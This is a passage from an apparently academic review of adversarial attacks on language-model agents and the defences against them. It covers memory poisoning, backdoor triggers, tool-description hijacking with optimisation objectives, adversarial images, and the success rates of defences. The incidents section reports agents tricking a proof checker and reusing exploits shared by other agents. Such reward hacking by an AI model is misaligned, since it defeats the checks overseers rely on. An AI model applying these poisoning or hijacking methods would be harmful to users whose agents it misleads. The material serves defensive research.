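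The attack in *MemoryGraft* (2025) comes closest to the reusable demonstrations of the earlier sections. The attacker uses ordinary-looking documents, such as README files, to plant false records of successful past tasks. *MemoryGraft* reports that an agent that later faces a similar task retrieves these records and imitates their procedure, even without a trigger in the query. As in Vaid's experiments, the examples are persuasive because they appear to have worked before.

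Many newer memory systems extract what seems important from an interaction and rewrite it before storing it, which can remove a planted record or separate it from its trigger. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks fail for this reason, and introduces one that survives both steps. The attacker only needs to talk to the agent or supply a document that it will read, and success rates were up to 95%. The attack is a backdoor, so it doesn't target ordinary queries without the trigger. The paper also criticises MINJA for needing poisoned text specific to each target query. That seems too strong, because Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on separate queries, though always about the chosen subject.

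| Attack | Access to memory | What the later query must contain | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Direct writing of a few records | A trigger | 62.6% on average, end to end |
| MINJA | An ordinary account and shared memory | The chosen subject | 76.8% on average |
| MemPoison | Conversation, or a document that the agent reads | A trigger | Up to 95% |

The success rates are not comparable, because the attacks had different goals and the last figure is a maximum.

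### When correct records crowd out poisoned ones

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless queries that other users sent during the attack. In the hospital database, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 such queries to 31.1% with 100. It hardly changed on the shopping agent. They suggest that queries about different patients are so similar in form that the harmless records compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval.

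None of those harmless queries mentioned the chosen subject. In real use, a hospital agent's memory would probably already hold correct records about the patient. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with six correct records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient. MINJA's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 53% to zero, although the attacker still stored nearly all of the poisoned records. The correct examples apparently outweighed the false ones in the prompt.

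The drop is striking, but the experiment was narrow. It used one pair of patients, one test question and only two attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues had used 15. Doubling the attack queries to four made no significant difference. A more persistent attacker, or one who targeted a patient with no earlier records, might do better.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks five memory systems. The attacker adds one piece of text to something the agent reads during a task and then does nothing more. Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in later tasks, when the text could influence the agent only through memory. They also had a second model revise the text repeatedly, testing each version on artificial task sequences and keeping the one that worked most often. These sequences serve the same purpose as the sample queries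 in the 2023 experiment.

The table shows the percentage of later tasks on which the attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. In the last column, memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the later tasks came from four areas of work instead of one.

| Memory system | Original text | Optimised text | Memory with earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
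| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

Optimising the text helped on every system, sometimes by making it more persuasive rather than easier to retrieve. On Letta, the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved the text rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. Multiplying 72.2% by 64.1% gives the 46.3% in the table. The optimised text also worked on other recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

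Earlier conversations mainly weakened retrieval. On A-MEM and Memora, the retrieval rate was more than 30 points lower than with the same mixture of tasks and no history, while the agent followed the retrieved text about as often. Although the success rate per task was low, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the task sequences on Memora.

This benchmark shows that text tuned on practice tasks can work on new ones through memory. But the planted text is an instruction, not a worked example, so the benchmark provides little evidence about adversarial demonstrations in particular. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies a closer case, in which a malicious agent in a team poisons the record of past collaborations. There, a memory system that processes records selectively cut retrieval of the poisoned ones from 86.6–100% to 51.3–58.3%.

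Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents that store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack on agents that search the web works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so a system that deletes duplicates would stop it.

### Tool descriptions and images

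The idea of optimising on some queries and reusing the result on others has spread beyond demonstrations. An agent chooses among software tools by reading a short description of each, and those descriptions, like demonstrations, stay in place as the queries change. Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, added a string δ to one tool's description to make the model call that tool whatever the user wanted. They searched for the string that minimised the total loss over a batch of n queries:

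Σ_j −log P( target tool | tool list with δ, q_j )

where q_j is query j. Transferable-advICL attacks its sample queries one at a time, but this search adds up the loss over all of them and follows the gradient, so it requires the model's weights.

The attack succeeded on 66.7% to 100% of the queries in the batch and on 62.5% to 81.9% of new ones, so most of its effectiveness carried over to unseen queries. The new queries may not always have been very different from those in the batch, because some batches consisted of paraphrases of a single request or the same request with different details. On other models, success fell to between 11.2% and 27.6%. All the target models were small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters.

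Images offer a similar opportunity, because a user may ask several questions about the same picture. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, made faint changes to an image so that a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, would always give one chosen response. Unlike the attack on tools, theirs optimises each image with a single question. To make the result carry over to other questions, it adds a penalty unless the model pays much more attention to the image than to the question:

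average attention to image tokens / average attention to question tokens ≥ r

where r is a threshold set by the attacker. The table compares this method with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that only raises the probability of the chosen response. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Attack | Same question | Similar questions | Questions unrelated to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
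| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

Much like advICL on RTE, PGD on InternVL-2.5 succeeds almost every time on the query it was made for and almost never on others. The improvement from the extra penalty is also relevant to Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that GGI works by drawing attention away from the query. Their only evidence was an attention map from one prompt, while the new attack deliberately changed the attention and transferred better. But the new method also changes the step size during the search, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Nobody has yet tried the same penalty on demonstrations.

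### Incidents outside controlled tests

Every success rate so far comes from a controlled test, but there are also reports of agents picking up bad behaviour from one another without an attacker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library, to which the platform automatically added every accepted proof. The researchers had not designed a cheat, but one agent found a way to trick the checker, and others looking for good technique then came across its fraudulent proofs.

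The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an unplanned case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. It is unclear how much the messages caused this behaviour, because the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may mainly have helped agents that were already misbehaving.

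People also deliberately manipulate deployed systems. *When Agents Remember Too Much* mentions recent incidents in which people misled Meta's customer-support agents with false information. Yang and colleagues cite threat reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the security company Socket as evidence that planted text can persist in memory. Microsoft's report, from February 2026, concerns the manipulation of AI memory for profit. These reports illustrate the risk that an agent will store an instruction and keep obeying it.

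None of these incidents, as the sources describe them, involves demonstrations optimised to mislead a model on unseen queries. An attacker who can plant a plain instruction or a false statement may have little reason to optimise demonstrations. An attack that used optimised demonstrations would also be hard to recognise afterwards, since a few odd words in a stored example look like an ordinary mistake.

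## Defences and how well they hold

A defender often can't tell which demonstrations an attacker has altered, so the simplest defences leave them all in the prompt and try to outweigh the altered ones. Others filter the text, train the model on attacks, control who may supply demonstrations, or combine answers from several prompts. Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attacks that weren't designed to get past them, so the published results are probably too favourable.

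### Adding clean demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues defend a prompt that contains adversarial demonstrations by adding a few clean ones (two, for example). The defender needs some labelled examples that the attacker has not touched, but does not have to change the model or identify the adversarial demonstrations. The researchers tried placing the clean demonstrations either first or last, just before the query.

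GGI's target answer is "Positive", so Zhou and colleagues measure recovery on negative reviews alone. The performance recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that a defence restores:

recovery rate = (accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

On SST-2, Vicuna-7b classified 81.4% of negative reviews correctly with clean demonstrations, 19.0% under attack, and 69.6% when clean demonstrations were added before the adversarial ones. The defence recovered 50.6 of the 62.4 percentage points lost to the attack, a recovery rate of 81.1%. The table gives recovery rates, in percent, for prompts with four adversarial demonstrations.

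| Model | Dataset | Clean ones first | Clean ones last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | SST-2 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| OPT-6.7b | Rotten Tomatoes | 65.1 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna-7b | SST-2 | 81.1 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7b | Rotten Tomatoes | 86.3 | 0 |
| LLaMA-13b | SST-2 | 73.7 | 0 |
| LLaMA-13b | Rotten Tomatoes | 80.6 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | SST-2 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | Rotten Tomatoes | 65.8 | 63.0 |

Placing the clean demonstrations at the front worked better in seven of the eight rows. The exception was LLaMA3.1-8b on SST-2, and position hardly mattered for that model on either dataset. As an explanation for the front's advantage, Zhou and colleagues point to attention maps in which the model attends mostly to the front of the prompt. Another possible reason is that clean demonstrations can change the hidden states of adversarial ones only if the clean ones come first. Neither reason explains the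 LLaMA3.1-8b results. In tests on requests that a model should refuse, the end was the better position.

The recovery rate ignores positive reviews, so a defence that made the model always answer "Negative" would score above 100%. The models here still leaned towards the attacker's answer instead. With clean demonstrations first, LLaMA3.1-8b mislabelled 58% of the negative SST-2 reviews, compared with 8% without an attack.

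A defender who has trusted demonstrations could also use only those. With two clean demonstrations alone, LLaMA3.1-8b classified 86.0% of negative SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 41.8% when the adversarial ones were also in the prompt. Two clean demonstrations alone also did better for every other model and dataset in the table, by 8 to 32 points. Adding clean demonstrations therefore makes sense mainly when the defender can't remove the suspect ones, as when a model publisher supplies them without showing the user. But such a user can presumably add text only after the hidden demonstrations, and adding clean demonstrations there recovered no accuracy on Vicuna-7b.

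Chu and colleagues tested the defence on BAM-ICL, their attack on demonstrations that arrive one at a time. They put as many clean demonstrations in front as there were altered ones, which doubles the number of examples in each prompt. BAM-ICL's success rate fell less than GGI's, especially in longer prompts, though they show this only in a chart. Part of the difference may be because a success rate that starts lower has less room to fall. It would be better to compare the success rates after the defence.

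### Choosing which clean examples to add

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, select the clean demonstrations instead of drawing them at random. They designed the method for backdoors, which need a trigger in the query. On their account, the model learns two concepts from a poisoned prompt, the real task θ₁ and the attack θ₂, and its answer mixes the two:

P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, θ₁) · P(θ₁ | S, x) + P(y | x, θ₂) · P(θ₂ | S, x)

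Here S is the set of demonstrations and x is the query. Let r be the ratio P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S), which is how strongly the demonstrations favour the task over the attack. Ren and colleagues derive the bound

probability that the attack succeeds ≤ 1 / (1 + r)

Each clean demonstration multiplies r by the probability of its label under the task divided by that label's probability under the attack. If r starts at 0.1, the bound is 91%. Six clean demonstrations that each multiply r by 1.5 would raise it to about 1.14 and lower the bound to 47%.

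A defender can't measure r, so the bound can help in designing a defence but guarantees nothing about a particular prompt. The theory also treats demonstrations as separate pieces of evidence whose order doesn't matter, which doesn't fit the results on Vicuna-7b. The theory fits GGI poorly too, because the model follows the rule "always answer Positive" even though GGI's demonstrations include correctly labelled negative reviews, which are evidence against that rule.

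ICLShield chooses its examples from a clean labelled dataset in two ways.

1. **Similarity.** Half are the examples whose embeddings are closest to those of the poisoned demonstrations. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but an example that resembles it and still has the right label should count strongly against the attack.
2. **Confidence.** The other half are the examples whose correct labels the model finds most probable when it has the poisoned demonstrations in its prompt.

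Ren and colleagues tested ICLShield on ICLAttack, which plants a trigger in the demonstrations, and on BadChain, which plants a false step in worked reasoning. Across eleven open models, ICLShield lowered the attacks' success rate by 29 points on average. Two earlier defences, Onion and back-translation, each lowered it by only about 3 points. Onion deletes improbable words, and back-translation translates the text into another language and back. The table shows results for ICLAttack in percent, with accuracy measured on queries without the trigger.

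| Model | Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ICLShield | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NEO-2.7B | AG News | 97.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | SST-2 | 99.8 | 30.4 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| OPT-66B | SST-2 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 47.6 | 17.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | SST-2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

The defence sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy by a large amount. The loss reached 19 points on OPT-66B and averaged 12 points on AG News across four models. GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy, but the attack had barely worked on it even without the defence.

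Much of ICLShield's benefit may come from adding clean examples, regardless of how they are selected. On GPT-NEO-1.3B, the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time without a defence and 36.0% with ICLShield. Ren and colleagues report that randomly chosen examples did 9.2% worse than ICLShield. If they mean percentage points, random examples reduced the success rate to about 45%. Another passage suggests larger gaps, so how much the selection contributes is uncertain.

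The similarity step could backfire if the attacker has also poisoned the supposedly clean dataset. It selects examples that resemble the poisoned demonstrations, so it would tend to select other poisoned ones. Ren and colleagues did not test this case or any attack that works without a trigger.

### Filtering improbable text

A filter is meant to find and remove the altered text. Many filters flag text with high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts it poorly. Zhou and colleagues used LLaMA-13b to measure the perplexity of 100 prompts from each attack. Typing errors raised perplexity well above the level of clean prompts, while the ordinary words that GGI adds raised it only slightly.

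Averaging hides such words. Suppose a clean prompt has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 15, and an attacker adds four words to which the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 each. Ignoring any effect on neighbouring words, the new perplexity is

exp( (200 · ln 15 + 4 · ln 100,000) / 204 ) ≈ 17.8

The predictability of the whole prompt is within the normal range, although each added word is extremely improbable. Onion therefore checks words one at a time and deletes any whose removal makes the text much more predictable. Zhou and colleagues tested Onion on GGI and measured the following recovery rates, in percent.

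| Model | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 17.0 | 36.6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 77.6 | 73.0 |
| LLaMA-13b | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 0 | 0 |

(The last zero is generous. Onion lowered accuracy on negative reviews there from 33.8% to 27.0%, which is a recovery rate of −11%.)

Onion worked nearly as well as clean demonstrations on Vicuna-7b, so GGI's words are not always hard to find. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why Onion failed on the LLaMA models. GGI learns different words for each model, and some may be odder than others.

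BAM-ICL replaces words, whereas GGI adds them, and BAM-ICL's text reads more naturally. Chu and colleagues report that filtering and detection within single demonstrations lowered BAM-ICL's success rate by 19.63 and GGI's by 39.83, presumably in percentage points. Across several demonstrations, the drops were much closer, at 19.66 and 22.32. A label check might work better against BAM-ICL edits that reverse a review's meaning, because a trusted model that labels each demonstration without seeing the others should give a different label from the stored one. The check would probably miss GGI's added words.

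Filters also damage good text. Ren and colleagues found that Onion lowered ordinary accuracy on SST-2 for ten of eleven models, by up to 6.6 points. False alarms are another problem in a large pool. If 25 of 10,000 examples are altered and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, that makes about 100 false alarms. Even if the filter also catches all 25 altered examples, four out of five flagged examples will be harmless. Discarding everything flagged would barely shrink the pool, but having people review it would take time.

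Google's experience with its Gemini models suggests that a perplexity filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would not add much safety either. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied malicious instructions planted in emails and calendar entries. Their best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time against such a filter, because it used fluent sentences.

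### Changing the order

BAM-ICL makes larger changes at the positions where they are predicted to do the most harm, so shuffling the demonstrations could weaken it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this but give no figures, though their other results suggest a rough size for the effect. With 12 demonstrations on SST-2, learning how to divide the changes among positions raised the success rate against OPT-1.3B by about 11 percentage points. If shuffling removed only that gain, the attack would keep most of its effectiveness.

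Shuffling the demonstrations takes almost no computation, though accuracy varies with their order even without an attack. Shuffling should do little against ICLPoison, which alters each example separately and targets systems that already draw examples at random. GGI's words kept working when the researchers attached them to other demonstration sets, so they probably don't depend much on order either.

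### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model to give correct answers to prompts that an attacker has altered. Anwar and colleagues tried this on their eight-layer regression transformers. At each training step, they attacked the current model using five steps of gradient search, then trained it to predict well under that kind of attack.

Models trained on attacks that altered three demonstrations also resisted attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacker changed the vectors. The test attacks used a longer search than the training attacks, which strengthens the result. Adding 100,000 adversarial training steps after 500,000 ordinary ones worked about as well as adversarial training from the start, so a developer would not have to train a new model.

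Protection carried over less well between types of attack. Training on altered labels helped only modestly against altered vectors, and vice versa. Training on altered vectors hardly reduced accuracy on clean prompts, but training on altered labels reduced it moderately.

Deeper transformers can apparently learn to discount pairs that don't fit, unlike the one-layer model in the single-pair theorem. Anwar and colleagues warn that regression is a simple task and that language models may not learn the same skill as easily.

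Longer prompts are a limited defence because they helped these transformers only when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed. They would help against someone who can insert only three bad examples, but would do little against someone who controls a tenth of the pool.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) extends adversarial training to a model that learns by trial and error. The model chooses its next action using a record, held in its context, of its past actions and the reward for each, and its weights don't change. The attacker falsifies some of the rewards, which play much the same role as labels in demonstrations.

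In the simplest test, the model chose among five options 500 times and had to find the one with the highest average reward. The attacker could falsify the reward for 40% of these choices. The researchers trained the model and a population of attackers together, so that each side kept adjusting to the other. Some attackers applied a fixed change to each option's reward, while others watched the model's choices and adapted during the attack. The table shows average regret, which is the total true reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

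| Training | Adapting attacker | Fixed attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| Against fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Against adapting attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |

Training against fixed attackers cut regret by almost two thirds when the attacker was fixed, but gave no clear protection against one that adapted. The regret figures compared in the adaptive case, 97.9 and 88.1, each have a margin of about 20. Training against adapting attackers helped in both cases but raised average regret when there was no attack. In a separate navigation task, adversarial training lowered the reward by 13% when there was no attack.

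Training a model against fixed attackers did not protect it from random changes to the rewards. Its regret under those changes was 38.7, compared with 37.2 for a model without adversarial training. It had learned to handle only the patterns that its training attackers used.

For language models, the nearest evidence again concerns planted instructions. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on successful attacks paired with safe responses. They conclude that this can make a model harder to attack without noticeably worsening its performance on other tasks, but they do not consider it sufficient alone. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a separate filter that checks each sentence against the user's request and the surrounding text. Using disguised attacks for a larger share of the training often made the filter considerably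 more secure, but made the agent moderately less useful. GGI's stray words are not instructions, so such a filter might well miss them.

### Checking where examples came from

A system can also check who supplied each demonstration and whether anyone has changed it since. In a signed example store, the author or a reviewer attaches a digital signature to each input and its label. The system verifies the signature just before it builds the prompt, and rejects any example that has changed by even one character, however natural the edit looks.

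Checking signatures on demonstrations would stop an attacker who intercepts them on their way to the model, as in BAM-ICL, provided the author signed them before the interception. It would also expose a malicious retrieval tool like the one in DICE.

A valid signature shows only that the text is unchanged since it was signed, not that it was harmless then. A publisher can sign its own adversarial demonstrations, and a registered contributor can sign poisoned reviews. Agent memory is even harder to protect with signatures, because in MINJA an ordinary user misleads the agent into writing the false records itself, so the agent's signature on them would be valid. Recording which user's session produced each record would help more, since the system could then keep one user's records out of another user's prompts. However, the agent would lose anything useful it could learn from other people's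 sessions.

Records of origin also let a system limit how many demonstrations in a prompt come from one contributor, and remove all of a contributor's examples once one proves bad. Signatures take little computation and don't affect the model's accuracy. The main drawbacks are that people have to manage the keys and review examples before signing them, and that the system has to exclude useful examples of unknown origin.

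### Voting over separate groups of demonstrations

A cap on the number of altered demonstrations is much more useful if each one has limited influence on the answer. Suppose a system splits 15 demonstrations into five groups of three, asks the model the same query once with each group, and returns the most common answer. Each altered demonstration can then change at most one vote.

In the example vote count below, the query is a positive review, and all five groups answer correctly before the attack. Each altered demonstration is in a different group and changes that group's vote, which is the worst case.

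| Altered demonstrations | Votes for "Positive" | Votes for "Negative" | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Positive |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Positive |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Positive |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Negative |

In general, let a be the number of votes for the winning label, b the number for the runner-up, and t the largest number of demonstrations that the attacker could have altered. Each altered demonstration can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The final answer therefore cannot depend on the attack if

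a − b > 2t

The rule works even though the defender sees only the votes after any tampering, because undoing changes to t demonstrations could also move the gap by at most 2t. If at most one demonstration is bad, a vote of four to one is safe because the gap of three exceeds two. A vote of three to two is not safe, since the gap is only one. The rule requires that altering one demonstration does not move others between groups, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

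Voting gives a certified bound, a guarantee that holds for every attack within the stated limit. Shi and colleagues write that formal worst-case guarantees for machine learning models are currently limited to small models in toy settings. Voting avoids that difficulty because its guarantee comes from counting votes and does not depend on how the model processes a prompt. However, the answer may still be wrong, since voting guarantees only that the attack did not change it.

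The guarantee is also useless when the attacker has altered every demonstration, as in the main tests of Transferable-advICL, GGI and BAM-ICL. It suits a pool in which a few contributors are dishonest. If a tenth of the pool is poisoned, a single prompt with 15 random demonstrations has a 79% chance of containing at least one bad one. If those 15 are split into five groups of three, the chance that at least three groups contain a bad one is about 13%.

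Smaller groups would be safer, but each call to the model would include fewer demonstrations, which usually lowers accuracy. Voting would recover some of this loss if the groups led to different mistakes. The system also has to call the model once per group for every query. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues tested voting against their attacks.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

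A defence can stop an existing attack only because the attacker didn't expect it. Shi and colleagues measured how much this matters for eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Their attacker plants text meant to make the model send out a user's private information. The attacker optimises this text on practice conversations, much as Transferable-advICL uses sample queries, and the researchers then test it on other conversations.

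Each defence was tested against three search methods in two ways. In the non-adaptive test, the attacker optimised the text on an undefended model and only then tried it against the defence. In the adaptive test, the defence was in place throughout the search. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations.

In the other eight cases, the attacker who had ignored the defence did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the search's feedback noisy without making the model much safer, so the search fails even though a successful attack exists. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the more successful one.

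One of the eight defences, which resembles the use of clean demonstrations, put a description of such attacks and worked examples before the retrieved text. It was only marginally successful, even against non-adaptive attacks. A plain warning after the retrieved text worked much better. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to position, though the wording also differed. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it could also block users who wanted to share it.

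An adaptive test of clean demonstrations would be easy to run. The attacker would put clean demonstrations C̃ in the prompt during GGI's search and look for added words that minimise

−log P( V(y_T) | C̃, C′, s(x, _) )

averaged over many random choices of C̃. Here C′ is the adversarial set and y_T is the label that the attacker wants. The attacker would not need to know which clean examples the defender would use, only that there would be some. Zhou and colleagues report no such test, so their recovery rates show how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't expect it. For a perplexity filter, the attacker would add a penalty for improbable words to the same loss. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik note that existing filters for planted instructions tend to fail when attackers adapt their wording.

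Knowing the defence helps an attacker less against signatures and voting. The attacker still can't forge a signature without the key, and the vote count holds as long as the attacker corrupts at most t demonstrations. The defender does have to be right about who holds the keys for signatures, and about how many demonstrations could be bad for voting.

### Which attackers each defence covers

| Defence | Covers | Misses | Cost |
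|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations placed first | GGI in a shared prompt, in part | Much of BAM-ICL; hidden prompts that the user can't put text in front of | Trusted examples and longer prompts |
| ICLShield | Triggers planted in demonstrations | Poison in the supposedly clean dataset; no tests on attacks without triggers | Up to 19 points of ordinary accuracy |
| Perplexity filters | Typing errors; GGI on some models | Natural-looking word changes | Up to 6.6 points of accuracy with Onion, plus false alarms |
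| Reordering | Possibly part of BAM-ICL | Pools from which the system already draws at random | Very little computation, but accuracy varies with order |
| Adversarial training | Altered pairs and false rewards in small models | Attacks unlike those used in training | Extra training and some clean performance |
| Signed example store | Changes made after signing | Dishonest authors and publishers; agents misled into writing false records | Key management and review |
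| Voting over separate groups | A few bad demonstrations from a pool | Prompts in which most or all demonstrations are bad | One model call per group, each with fewer demonstrations |
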